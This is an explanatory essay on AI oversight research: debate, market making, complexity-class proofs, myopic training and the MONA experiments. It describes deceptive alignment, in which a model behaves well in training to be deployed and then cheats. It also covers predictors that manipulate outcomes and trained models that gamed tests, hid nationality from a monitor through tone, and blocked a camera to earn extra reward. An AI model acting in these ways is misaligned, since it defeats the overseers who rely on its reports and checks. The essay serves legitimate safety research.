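The halving trick works only if Bob knows which half is wrong. In 2020 Beth Barnes described what happens when he doesn't, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

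Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two different large primes. Both models can quickly test that the claim is false, but finding the factors would take far more computation than either has available. Alice divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false, but Bob can only guess which. If he guesses correctly, Alice divides that range into ten again. The chance that he guesses correctly in all of five rounds is one in 100,000, so Alice nearly always wins, even though both models can tell that her original claim is false.

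According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscation also appeared in Barnes's earlier experiments without anyone planning it. Market making does not require anyone to locate the flaw, and here the adversary could show the judge the quick test. But most questions have no such test, so the adversary may have to say that a long argument contains a mistake somewhere, and the judge has to decide how much weight to give that claim.

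### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with the problem by letting Bob say how doubtful he is instead of making him find the mistake. Alice becomes the prover, who makes claims and breaks them into smaller ones. Bob becomes the estimator, who gives probabilities. The game runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its probability that the answer is yes.
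2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right. It also breaks the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from the old one, the prover earns the difference for having named the right direction and pays it for having named the wrong one. The estimator's reward is the opposite.
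5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the game returns to step 2.
6. When a claim is small enough, a human judges it, and the human's verdict takes the place of the new probability in step 4.

Suppose the prover says that a bridge is safe. The estimator gives this a probability of 0.60, which the prover calls too low. The prover then argues that the bridge is safe if both the girders and the foundations are sound. If the estimator gives each a probability of 0.90 and treats them as independent, the implied probability that the bridge is safe rises to 0.81, and the prover earns the increase of 0.21. The prover next picks the girders and calls 0.90 too low. If a human finds that they are sound, the prover earns another 0.10.

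These figures leave out a small reward the prover gets at the start, which increases with the probability the estimator assigns to the prover's answer. They also leave out the greater weight given to later rounds, which keeps an estimator from gaining by giving a false probability early on and then losing only a little when the prover exposes it.

In the prime-number example, the estimator can assign a probability close to zero that the number is prime and treat each of the ten ranges as equally likely to be the one that contains a factor. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing in step 4. The estimator gives a probability of 0.90 to each subclaim that a range contains no factor. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and argues that its probability is too low, it has a 90% chance of gaining 0.10 and a 10% chance of losing 0.90, for an average of zero. The prover no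 longer benefits from hiding the flaw, because it can't find the flaw either.

The paper's guarantee has two parts. An honest prover earns a positive reward on average against any estimator, provided its argument is stable and it knows whether each subclaim is true. For any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward roughly proportional to how often its answers are correct. If the prover can nearly always meet both conditions, it answers almost every question correctly in an equilibrium where the estimator responds to the prover's strategy.

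An argument is stable if small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small. The bridge argument has ρ = 2, because a mistake about either the girders or the foundations would overturn it. A proof with 100 essential steps has ρ = 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast such proofs with the argument that a drug is effective because a majority of published studies, two-thirds, found that it was. That argument has ρ = 4 however many studies there are, since a quarter of the favourable ones would have to be wrong to overturn it. The drawback of requiring stability is that a prover whose only argument is unstable loses even when it is right.

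The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original 2025 version's definition of stability. The estimator's computing needs remain a problem, because the paper's bound on them includes a factor of 8^q, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs the estimator using the true answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training would find it.

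*Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes finding a more practical procedure. It also includes the question of whether someone could restore the counterarguments of the original debate, which the new game lacks.

The first attempt to train such a system failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with one to eight billion parameters on questions about long passages. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed near 60% and the prover hardly changed from its starting point. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn through training, but their models were so small that a lack of ability could also explain the failure.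 They did not test obfuscated arguments.

### The estimator and the predictor

Like the predictor in market making, the estimator gives probabilities instead of defending an answer, and it trains against a model that is rewarded when a probability has to change. The prover's reward in step 4 is the distance between an old probability and a new one, much like that of the adversary in market making. However, the prover has to name the direction of the change in advance and gets a negative reward if it is wrong, whereas the adversary's reward is never negative.

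The predictor in market making forecasts what a person will believe after reading the whole transcript, even if that belief is mistaken, whereas the estimator gives the probability that a claim is true. With the estimator, a person checks only one small claim at the end. This smaller check avoids the reading burden behind Shah's objection, but mistakes that people make consistently about small claims can still distort training. AISI lists these systematic errors as an unsolved problem.

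The estimator also plays a zero-sum game against the prover, so it has theoretical support that the predictor lacks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the estimator's responses stay close to the best available. After training, the user receives the prover's answer and the estimator is no longer needed, whereas in market making the developers keep the model that gives probabilities and discard the one that argues.

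## Letting arguments cite the predictor, and the likeness to amplification

Hubinger's answer to Shah's adding task uses the predictor's subtotals instead of the adversary's. If the predictor already gives the right sums for short lists, an argument about a longer list can use those sums, and the judge only has to check one addition.

### A list of four numbers

Suppose the list is 3, 8, 5, 12, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. The judge decides in advance to accept two kinds of argument and ignore everything else:

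1. If the list has one number, the sum is that number.
2. If the list is longer, the predictor's most likely answer for the first half is x, its most likely answer for the second half is y, and x + y = z, so the sum is z.

An unexploitable predictor is one whose answers no acceptable argument would change. Hubinger proves by induction that such a predictor gives the right sum before reading any arguments.

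The base case is a list with one number. If the predictor answered 9 for a list containing only 8, the adversary could use the first rule, the judge would answer 8, and the prediction would have to change. So an unexploitable predictor answers 8.

The inductive step assumes the predictor is right about all shorter lists. The only acceptable argument for the list 3, 8 therefore cites 3 and 8 and arrives at 11, so any other prediction would be exploitable. The same reasoning gives 17 for the second pair, and then 28 for the whole list.

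| List | Subtotals the argument cites | Answer the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Any single number | None | The number itself |
| 3, 8 | 3 and 8 | 11 |
| 5, 12 | 5 and 12 | 17 |
| 3, 8, 5, 12 | 11 and 17 | 28 |

For a list of 1,024 numbers, the judge still checks only one addition, but much of the work has moved into training. Repeatedly halving the list down to single numbers produces 2,047 questions, and the proof requires the predictor to be unexploitable on all of them.

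The proof does not consider an adversary that offers no acceptable argument. If the transcript has room for only one argument, as in Hubinger's later proofs, the judge would then have no argument on which to base an answer. If the predictor had forecast the sum, the adversary could earn a reward by withholding it, as in the game with one coin. One fix, which Hubinger does not mention, is for the judge to adopt the predictor's opening answer unless an acceptable argument leads to a different one. The adversary would then earn nothing by staying silent, but would still earn a reward for correcting a wrong opening answer.

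### Who chooses the smaller questions

In amplification, a person adding the same four numbers would ask one copy of the model for the sum of the first half and another for the sum of the second, then add the two replies. Market making with citations trains the predictor towards the same total from the same subtotals. In both schemes, the finished model gives the answer that a person would reach using the model's own answers to smaller questions.

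The main difference is that in amplification the person has to think of a useful way to split the problem into questions, while in market making the adversary looks for one and the person only has to recognise that it works. This could be an advantage when a good split is hard to find but easy to check. For example, a city official might never think to ask whether a contractor had replaced the bridge's corroded girders.

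However, the adversary chooses its citations to change the forecast. If the predictor is right about the whole list but wrong about one half, the adversary earns a reward by citing the predictor's wrong answer about that half.

### Relying on answers that nobody checked

Shah objected that the judge now has to trust the predictor on questions the judge cannot verify. Suppose that partway through training the predictor gives 12 as the sum of 3 and 8. The adversary cites 12 and 17, the judge confirms that they add up to 29, and training pushes the predictor towards 29 for the whole list. The judge followed the rules and added correctly, but the training target is wrong. Shah thought citations would make such bad targets much more likely.

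Another commenter asked what happens if the predictor is right only some of the time. With a longer list, at least one of the answers to the smaller questions is more likely to be wrong, and then training may not reward the correct total. Suppose the predictor has a 1% chance of making a new mistake on each smaller question, independently of the others, and that mistakes never cancel out. The target for the whole list is then correct 94% of the time for four numbers and 74% of the time for 16. For 1,024 numbers, it is correct about once in 850 million attempts.

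A real model's mistakes would not be independent, and a model that had learned to add would make few of them. But the calculation shows why we can infer little about a nearly perfect predictor from a proof about a perfect one. Debate theory has a similar difficulty. In the terms of prover-estimator debate, a sum is unstable because one wrong subtotal makes the total wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol that is simpler to run and analyse than prover-estimator debate, but it handles exactly the same class of sufficiently stable problems.

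Hubinger answered that his proof derives the predictor's accuracy on shorter lists from the predictor being unexploitable, rather than assuming it. The proof describes the limit of training on arbitrarily large amounts of data. This is a good answer to the charge of assuming the conclusion, but it does not show whether training with imperfect citations would approach that limit.

### Circular support

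Shah's second objection would apply even to an unexploitable predictor. Suppose the predictor answers 2 for 8 − 5 and 8 for 2 + 5. Both answers are wrong, but an argument for either one can cite the other, since if 2 + 5 is 8, then 8 − 5 must be 2, and vice versa. Shah asks the reader to imagine much longer equations, where the judge can check the algebra but not the result. If the judge accepts only these arguments, neither answer will ever change.

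Adding up a list of numbers avoids such circles because every citation refers to a shorter list, and every chain of citations ends at a single number that the judge can look up. Shah doubted that one could guarantee this for questions in general, since outside arithmetic it is often unclear which question is smaller. For example, neither the bridge's safety nor the inspector's reliability is obviously the simpler question, so someone might argue that the bridge is safe because a reliable inspector approved it, and that the inspector is reliable because the bridges they approve, including this one, are safe.

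Amplification has the same weakness. In Shah's example, a person who is asked "What is 100 + 100?" asks a second person "What is 2 × 100?" The second asks a third "What is 100 + 100?" The third has no one left to ask and guesses 150, which the others pass back as their answer. Adding more people doesn't help if they keep splitting the question in this way. Hubinger agreed that without progressively smaller questions, HCH can have several self-consistent sets of answers, and whatever selects among them could have a great deal of power over the result.

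Shah thought debate was less vulnerable to circular arguments, though he was unsure. A debate transcript shows the line of support for a claim, so an opponent can point out a circle if it is short enough to fit in the transcript. For longer circles, he hoped the debate would end in a stalemate instead of a win for the dishonest side. Another commenter proposed that debaters give up some of their score whenever they want to examine a claim more deeply. A debater whose support never ends in a claim that stands on its own would keep losing points and eventually lose the debate.

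### Ways to keep the citations honest

Hubinger suggested that the developers sometimes check a cited answer by treating it as a training question, perhaps choosing the questions where a check would be most useful. These checks need not add much human work. Suppose every argument cites two answers and the developers check each one with a probability of 10%, including the answers cited during those checks. Each original question then needs an average of 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or about 1.25, human judgements. If they checked half the citations, each level of smaller questions would add one more judgement on average, so a list of 1,024 numbers would need an average of 11.

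Random checks from the top rarely reach the bottom, though. At a 10% check rate, the chance of following a particular chain through ten levels is one in ten billion, so developers would also have to train directly on many short lists. Checks also don't prevent circular arguments by themselves, because a check on 2 + 5 may lead back to 8 − 5. At some point, the judge needs a way to settle a question without relying on the predictor.

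One commenter replied differently, suggesting that the judge only needs to find arguments from simpler cases more convincing than others. Suppose the adversary has used a complicated subtraction to mislead the judge about the sum of a list. In the next round, it can earn a reward by pointing out that the last number is 12 and the predictor gives 143 for the rest, so the total is 155. A judge who knows how the system works will also know that a half-trained predictor is more likely to be right about simpler questions. Correct answers would then spread from the simplest cases to harder ones during training. The commenter conceded that this is much less natural when it isn't obvious what counts as a simpler case.

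Shah also offered a reason for optimism. There may be so many ways to argue for a true claim that the predictor is very unlikely to make matching errors on all of them, and one good argument would be enough to break the circle. He and Hubinger both wanted to see experiments on this.

Hubinger and Shah disagreed about how much to expect from the judge. Hubinger believed that, at least in theory, a judge could avoid circles for any claim a computer can settle. Shah replied that this was like saying a person could, in theory, provide a perfect reward that captures everything they want.

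### What it means to access a complexity class

Hubinger's addition proof suggested that arguments citing the predictor could do much more than add numbers. On 16 July 2020 he published *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, which compares training schemes by the hardest class of problems each can solve under ideal conditions.

It assumes that the judge can solve any problem in P (the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly) but nothing harder, that the models can be arbitrarily powerful, and that the judge can question the models during training and get immediate answers.

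A scheme accesses a class if, for every problem in the class, the judge has some strategy under which any model with the best possible training loss answers every case correctly. The judge may be unable to verify those answers. Someone who knew the model was optimal would have reason to trust it, but the proofs give no way to tell whether a particular model is optimal.

Three of the classes are larger than the ones Shah used, NP and PSPACE:

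- EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, where the number of steps may double with each extra symbol in the question. One example is whether a player can force a win in chess on a board of any size, with no limit on the number of moves.
- NEXP contains the problems for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. The proof itself may be exponentially long.
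- R contains every yes-or-no problem that some program always answers correctly in the end, however much time and memory it needs.

Each class includes the ones before it, and EXP includes PSPACE. R still leaves out some problems, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop.

### The proof for EXP

Hubinger's proofs use a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer. It has a long tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a limited number of internal states. At each step, a fixed rule uses the current state and the symbol under the head to determine what to write, which way to move and which state to enter. The machine eventually stops with a yes or a no.

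For a problem in EXP, the machine may need so many steps and cells that nobody could write out its tape. But the judge can still refer to a particular moment. A run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps would outlast any real computer, yet the number of its last step has only 31 digits. The judge therefore accepts short arguments about three kinds of question:

1. What are the machine's state and the symbol under its head after step i? The argument cites the predictor's answers about the state and the symbols at and beside the head after the previous step, then applies the rule once.
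2. What symbol is j cells away from the head after step i? The argument cites the predictor's answers about how the head moved and what was in that cell one step earlier.
3. Does the machine answer yes or no? The argument names a step at which the machine stops and cites the predictor's answer about the state at that point.

The judge already knows how the machine starts, so an unexploitable predictor must be right about step 0. It must then be right about step 1, because the only acceptable arguments follow from correct answers about step 0. The same reasoning applies to each later step until the machine stops. This proof has the same structure as the addition proof, with earlier steps in place of shorter lists.

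The method works only if the judge can read the step numbers. If a machine ran for 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the number of a late step would be too long to write down, which is why this proof goes no further than EXP.

### The proof with pointers

Hubinger also allows messages to contain pointers to texts stored elsewhere. These texts can be of any length and can contain more pointers. The judge follows only the pointers needed.

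A question can now describe the machine's entire situation, using one pointer for the tape to the left of the head and another for the tape to the right. The judge has to decide whether the machine will answer yes or no when it continues from there. If the next step stops the machine, the judge can see the answer. Otherwise, an acceptable argument gives the next step and cites the predictor's answer for the resulting situation.

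This induction is on the number of steps remaining until the machine stops. The predictor must be right when one step remains, then when two remain, and so on. Since every problem in R has a machine that always stops, market making with pointers accesses R.

The need for the machine to stop is closely related to Shah's objection. If a machine returned to an earlier situation and repeated itself forever, the answer for each situation would depend on the answer for the next, and eventually on itself. A predictor would then be unexploitable whether it answered "yes" or "no" throughout the loop.

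### A lead that lasted six days

In Hubinger's original list, market making without pointers reached EXP, while the comparable forms of amplification reached only PSPACE. His proof for amplification copied the machine's whole tape into every question, so the tape had to be short, whereas his proof for market making used questions about one cell at a time.

A commenter pointed out that amplification could also use questions about single cells, and sketched a proof. Hubinger replied that he was already preparing one. He published it on 22 July, six days after the original list, according to the dates on the page for *AI safety via market making*.

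One detail had to change because amplification has no adversary. In market making, the adversary finds the step at which the machine stops. In amplification, the person instead calculates a number of steps that is certainly large enough and asks for the machine's state at that point. This gives the same answer because the machine stays in its final state after stopping. The adversary's ability to search is convenient, but it doesn't let market making reach a larger class of problems.

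| Class | Schemes on the revised list |
|---|---|
| P | Imitating human answers |
| PSPACE | Debate |
| EXP | Market making; imitative amplification with weak HCH; approval-based amplification; recursive reward modelling |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Market making with pointers; imitative amplification with strong HCH |

Weak HCH allows only ordinary text in its messages, while strong HCH also allows pointers. In approval-based amplification, a person with access to the model scores its answers instead of writing an answer for it to copy. Recursive reward modelling first trains a separate model to predict such scores. In Hubinger's proofs for both, the person scores each answer by how close it is to the one they would have given with the model's help, which makes the training equivalent to imitation.

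The entries are lower bounds, so a scheme might reach a larger class than the one listed beside it. Debate's place below market making doesn't establish that debate is weaker. Hubinger tried to extend the inductive proof to debate and failed, because the extended proof gave guarantees only for arguments short enough for the judge to assess. The list doesn't contradict Shah's comparison of market making with NP, which assumed that arguments can't cite the predictor. Shah accepted that market making could in the limit solve any problem that a computer can, provided that arguments can cite the predictor, the judge trusts the citations, and training still works.

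### From ideal models to real ones

One commenter argued that the results might be bad news. In practice, nobody can build a machine that solves large problems outside P, so if the ideal model for a training scheme would solve them, nobody can build that model either. Safety arguments about the ideal model then don't establish anything about the model developers actually get. Hubinger agreed that arguments about ideal models don't necessarily apply to real ones, but he did not think this counted against the schemes. He thought researchers would need to find guarantees that also hold for models that fall short of the ideal.

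Shah defended the proofs as a useful check. He has more confidence in a reinforcement learning method if someone has proved that it works under ideal conditions, even when those conditions never hold. But he found Hubinger's proofs less persuasive than the original proof for debate. Debate reaches PSPACE by narrowing a disagreement down until the judge can settle it, which is also how its supporters expect it to work with people. Hubinger's proofs rely on market making simulating a Turing machine one step at a time, and nobody expects it to answer practical questions that way.

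The classes also describe people's abilities poorly. Shah noted that he could solve small logic puzzles of a type that is hard in general, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P. A complexity class describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, but a person has a fixed amount of time and attention. Another commenter added that a problem can be in P without anyone knowing a fast way to solve it. An AI system that wrote the first good program for estimating the efficiency of a wind turbine would provide valuable help, even though the problem is in P.

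Later work on debate has taken up several of these complaints. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) criticised the original framework for assuming that an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines the judge's work, measured by how much of the transcript the judge has to inspect. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that even superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones, and concludes that theories of oversight should concentrate on what models can learn.

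Hubinger's results don't address any of these costs. They allow the predictor unlimited computing power and assume that training has already succeeded.

### Human judgement as a black box

Geoffrey Irving, who led the original work on debate, argued in 2025 that a result of this kind should also relativise before anyone relies on it for AI safety. A result relativises if it remains true when all the participants can consult the same oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Human judgement resembles an oracle because a model can ask people what they think but can't rewrite them as a set of equations.

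The test matters because some famous proofs fail it. Without an oracle, a single powerful prover can convince a fast checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. They translate the problem into equations, which the checker tests at random points. If the problem involves consulting an oracle, the translation would require the oracle's answers to questions for which it has none, such as one with an input halfway between yes and no. With a random oracle, one prover can no longer convince the checker for every problem in PSPACE, but two competing provers can. Debate between two models therefore has an advantage over a single persuasive model that the standard theorem doesn't show.

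*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* builds human judgement into debate theory in this way. Its main result is that if someone could correctly judge a computation by asking people about its steps, the right debate protocol needs only a constant number of those questions.

Irving did not say so, but Hubinger's proofs for market making should pass his test because they never translate the problem into equations. If a step of the machine consults the oracle, the judge can check it by asking the oracle the same question, provided the question is short enough to ask. But Irving regarded the test as necessary, not sufficient. It accounts for the limits of human intuition but not for those of the models.

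Pointers are a more serious problem. In the strongest debate protocol Irving discussed, the debaters can point into a table of unlimited size, an idea he credited to Christiano. He called this "very silly", because no computer will have unlimited memory, and a pointer into such a table could be too long for the judge to read. A reader worried that a dishonest debater could keep the judge busy forever. Irving replied that the judge's work stays within a fixed limit for a question of a given length, but that the debaters may have to do unlimited work in the background.

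Irving had earlier singled out the claim that market making reaches R if it can use opaque pointers. He suspected that this would not be the right theorem once someone accounted for practical obstacles, though he had no formal model to support this. One obstacle he named was limited human data, which the proof ignores. He still found market making interesting and thought a more realistic analysis, probably with a smaller complexity class, would be worth attempting.

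He also noted that these models leave out the effects of chance on a human judge. A given lie always works or never works on a fixed algorithm, but a risky lie occasionally works on a person, so a debater who is losing might try one.

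## Short-sighted training, cross-examination and oversight

Hubinger's proofs assume that the predictor has reached the lowest possible training loss. A model could reach that loss because its goal is to forecast the judge, or because it has another goal and forecasts well in order to be deployed. Researchers call the second case deceptive alignment. Hubinger thought developers could prevent it more easily in market making than in debate, mainly because market making can use models that optimize for only one step.

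### One step or one episode

An episode is one complete run on one question, and a step is one round within it. A model with per-episode myopia optimizes only for its reward in the current episode, and per-step myopia narrows this to its reward for the current step.

Deceptive alignment requires a longer view than either. Suppose a debater wants to win as many debates as possible, including those after training. It might argue honestly while developers test it, even when a lie would win, so that they deploy it and it can then cheat in thousands of debates. A debater that cares only about its present debate has no reason to do this. *AI safety via market making* concludes that debate basically requires this short-sightedness, or per-episode myopia.

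Debate can't easily use the stricter condition, because debaters are rewarded only when the judge picks a winner. In the holiday example, Alice has to open with a destination she can still defend after Bob's objections, so she has to plan across the whole debate. In market making, the adversary is rewarded as soon as the next prediction appears, so it never needs to plan further ahead.

Hubinger argued for per-step myopia because he expected developers to find it considerably easier to check than myopia over a whole debate. If a debater plans several statements ahead, developers have to find out whether its planning stops at the end of the debate or continues into the next one. With per-step myopia, they only have to find out whether the model plans over several steps at all.

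That seems right for the adversary, but the predictor is a harder case. Its opening forecast should account for arguments not yet made, so a good predictor has to predict how the exchange will probably go. An inspector would therefore find signs of planning ahead even in a predictor that works as intended, and would have to tell whether it is only anticipating the later rounds or also trying to influence them.

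The advantage is mainly over debate. Imitative amplification also needs myopia, because otherwise the model might learn to answer in ways that make the person consulting it easier to predict. But Hubinger noted that developers could check most forms of amplification for per-step myopia too.

### What a short-sighted model takes as given

A model that optimizes for only one step may choose its output in two ways. Hubinger wanted an adversary that takes the predictor as given and considers only what its current argument will cause. The other kind of model also considers the effects of having a policy that would produce that argument. Hubinger compared it to an agent that follows evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about everything correlated with it, or updateless decision theory, which chooses the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance.

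A model with a one-step objective could therefore still be deceptive. For example, it might reason that the same network makes the decision at every step, before and after deployment. Behaving well in training slightly reduces the reward at those steps, but it gets the network deployed, and the steps after deployment may offer much more reward. A model whose objective is the reward of a single step, but which chooses the policy that does best across all the steps it might be facing, would give up some reward in training to get deployed. A causal model would not, because behaving well now can't raise its reward at the current step.

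Gho and colleagues use "myopic" in a third sense, to describe agents that are "blind to past information", and expect this blindness to prevent long-term scheming. Both models in Hubinger's scheme read the whole transcript, so neither is myopic in this sense. Forgetting the past also doesn't prevent planning, since an agent with no memory of earlier rounds can still choose an argument for its effect on later ones.

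### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Optimizing only one step at a time does not fully prevent the predictor from influencing the outcome it forecasts. Its loss for each round depends on what the judge believes at the end of the run, so a forecast that influences the later arguments can lower that loss.

Suppose the transcript has room for one argument and the adversary has two available, one that would leave the judge at 0.95 and another that would leave the judge at 0.40. The adversary picks whichever is further from the forecast, and the two are equally far when the forecast is at their midpoint, 0.675. If the predictor takes the adversary's behaviour as given, the two models are in balance when the forecast is 0.675 and the adversary uses each argument half the time. The predictor's average loss is then 0.63.

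A predictor that exploits its influence would forecast 0.67 instead. The belief that the first argument produces is then slightly further from the forecast than the alternative, so the adversary always chooses that argument and the judge always ends at 0.95. The predictor's loss falls to 0.44, even though its forecast is well below the final belief it can predict. Someone who saw only the forecasts would almost certainly not notice the difference between 0.675 and 0.67.

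In a footnote, Hubinger distinguishes two kinds of predictor. A counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if its forecast had no influence. A Predict-O-Matic, named after a fictional prediction machine, chooses the forecast that will score best given the forecast's own influence on the outcome. Hubinger wants the first kind, although he accidentally asks for the second in the footnote's last sentence.

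The first kind can't be taken quite literally here, because the adversary is supposed to attack the forecast. A run in which the forecast had no influence would not be market making. A more workable requirement is that the predictor treat the adversary's behaviour as fixed and forecast the result.

Researchers call a forecast that affects its own outcome a performative prediction. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them. If the AI announces a probability *p*, the actual probability becomes

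*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

A forecast is self-fulfilling if the probability it announces is also the probability that results. Here there are three such forecasts, at 10%, 60% and 90%. The logarithmic rule gives these expected scores:

| Announced chance of a run | Resulting chance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.33 |
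| 97% | 94% | −0.25 |

The AI gets its best score by announcing about 97%. This forecast is slightly inaccurate, but it makes the bank run nearly certain, and near-certain events are easier to forecast. An AI that maximised its score would therefore help ruin the bank, even though it could have announced an equally self-fulfilling forecast of 10%.

A different scoring rule can solve only part of this. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for two outcomes, if a forecast's influence is limited, some proper scoring rule keeps the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to the resulting probability. But such a rule penalizes the same error exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can reduce the error below a certain minimum. This limit applies to open questions in market making, which have far more than three possible answers.

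The training method is more promising. Developers can treat the outcome as fixed each time they adjust the forecast, then observe the new outcome and repeat. Under suitable conditions, this leads to a self-fulfilling forecast without rewarding the model for choosing one such forecast over another. If the bank's AI announced the last observed probability each time, it would settle at 10% if it started below 60% and at 90% if it started above. The bank might still suffer a run, but the AI would not have caused the run in order to improve its score.

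This is a reason not to train the market-making predictor by reinforcement learning, which strengthens any forecast that scored well, including one that did so by steering the adversary. Developers can instead treat the judge's final belief as a fixed label and calculate how a slightly different forecast would have scored against it. Training then doesn't reward forecasts for influencing the adversary. A model might still learn to search for the forecast with the best expected score, and that search could find a manipulative one. The inspection Hubinger proposes is meant to catch this.

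### Scoring predictors against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) removes the incentive to manipulate by adding a second predictor. In its setting, a person asks what would happen under each option and then chooses one. Suppose a city must choose between two repairs for its bridge. The first works half the time and the second a quarter of the time, and the predictor receives a logarithmic score for whichever repair the city tries.

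If the predictor's forecasts are honest, the city picks the first repair and the predictor's expected score is −0.69. If it falsely gives the first repair only a 20% chance of working, the city picks the second, whose result is easier to forecast, and the expected score rises to −0.56. The city never tries the first repair, so it doesn't discover the false forecast.

Under joint scoring, two predictors with the same knowledge each receive their own score minus the other's. An outcome that is easier to predict raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains from steering the city towards it. If both claim that the first repair works 20% of the time, either can do better by telling the truth. The city then acts on the more favourable forecast and chooses the first repair, and the honest predictor beats the other by 0.22 on average. Hudson proves that the city makes the best choice in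 every equilibrium, and that no symmetric scoring rule can achieve this unless it is zero-sum.

Hudson also trained small networks on an artificial problem with eight options and eight outcomes. Without competition, the models learned to steer the simulated decision-maker's choice and eventually became less accurate about the options as a whole. Competing models kept getting more accurate, and the decision-maker did better. Competition also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. It worked faster than removing the incentive to manipulate, as long as the two competing forecasts weren't identical.

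The theory requires the predictors to know the same things. In a longer forum version, *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Hudson suggests using copies of one model. Each copy would have to treat only its own forecast as under its control, even though it knows the other copy will make the same one. Hubinger wanted the adversary to use this same causal reasoning, and Hudson says that ensuring models reason this way is an open problem.

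Joint scoring also doesn't carry over directly to market making. The options there would be the adversary's possible arguments, and the adversary chooses among them to shift the forecast, whereas Hudson's decision-maker wants a good outcome. In comments on the forum post, Hudson proposes the reverse, using debate or market making to help people understand a forecast with many possible outcomes. The debaters or the adversary would divide the outcomes into meaningful groups, and people could check their claims against the forecast.

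### Short-sighted training in practice

The main experimental evidence comes from Google DeepMind. In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested whether short-sighted training prevents a model from learning harmful plans that take several steps. The senior author, Shah, had criticised market making in 2020.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, so a model can learn to set up a trick now that earns reward later. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be. The model can still learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps look sensible to the overseer.

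In the first of three tasks, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which its bad programs then passed. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but did better on high-quality hidden tests. Both methods used the same feedback and differed only in how far back they credited earlier steps for later rewards.

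In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. Nationality predicted the right decision perfectly in the artificial data, while a positive cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in its tone, for instance describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

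The third task was a small grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected the box falling in, but an agent that blocked the camera could push in a second box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the data released from this experiment, an ordinarily trained neural network exploited the camera in 91.5% of cases. A MONA network did so in none and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

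The experiments were small, and the language models took only two steps. In the programming task, the researchers had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it was too good for training to improve. Even so, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that most methods for limiting how hard a system optimises had not been tested in frontier systems, and lists MONA as a notable exception.

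MONA limits a model's capability, because the model can't learn an excellent plan that its overseer fails to recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert players first took for a blunder. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose mistakes developers could usually still detect and fix.

The loss in performance may be much larger when the overseer is imperfect. Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the camera task with one that had learned from examples. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent did what it should only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, which is plausible because the run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that rarely completes its task also has few opportunities to cheat, so the lack of cheating is weak evidence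 of safety.

In another result directly relevant to market making, Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on what happened when a frozen copy of the model made the final decision. The training was still short-sighted, but the cheating returned because the model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy. They concluded that approval should depend on whether a step looks good to the overseer, not on its actual results.

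The adversary's reward in market making mostly satisfies this condition, since it depends on the next prediction and not on later events. The predictor's loss does not, because it depends on the judge's belief at the end of the run, after the adversary has seen the forecast and reacted to it, much as the frozen copy reacted to the summary. This is another reason to treat the judge's belief as a fixed label when adjusting the predictor.

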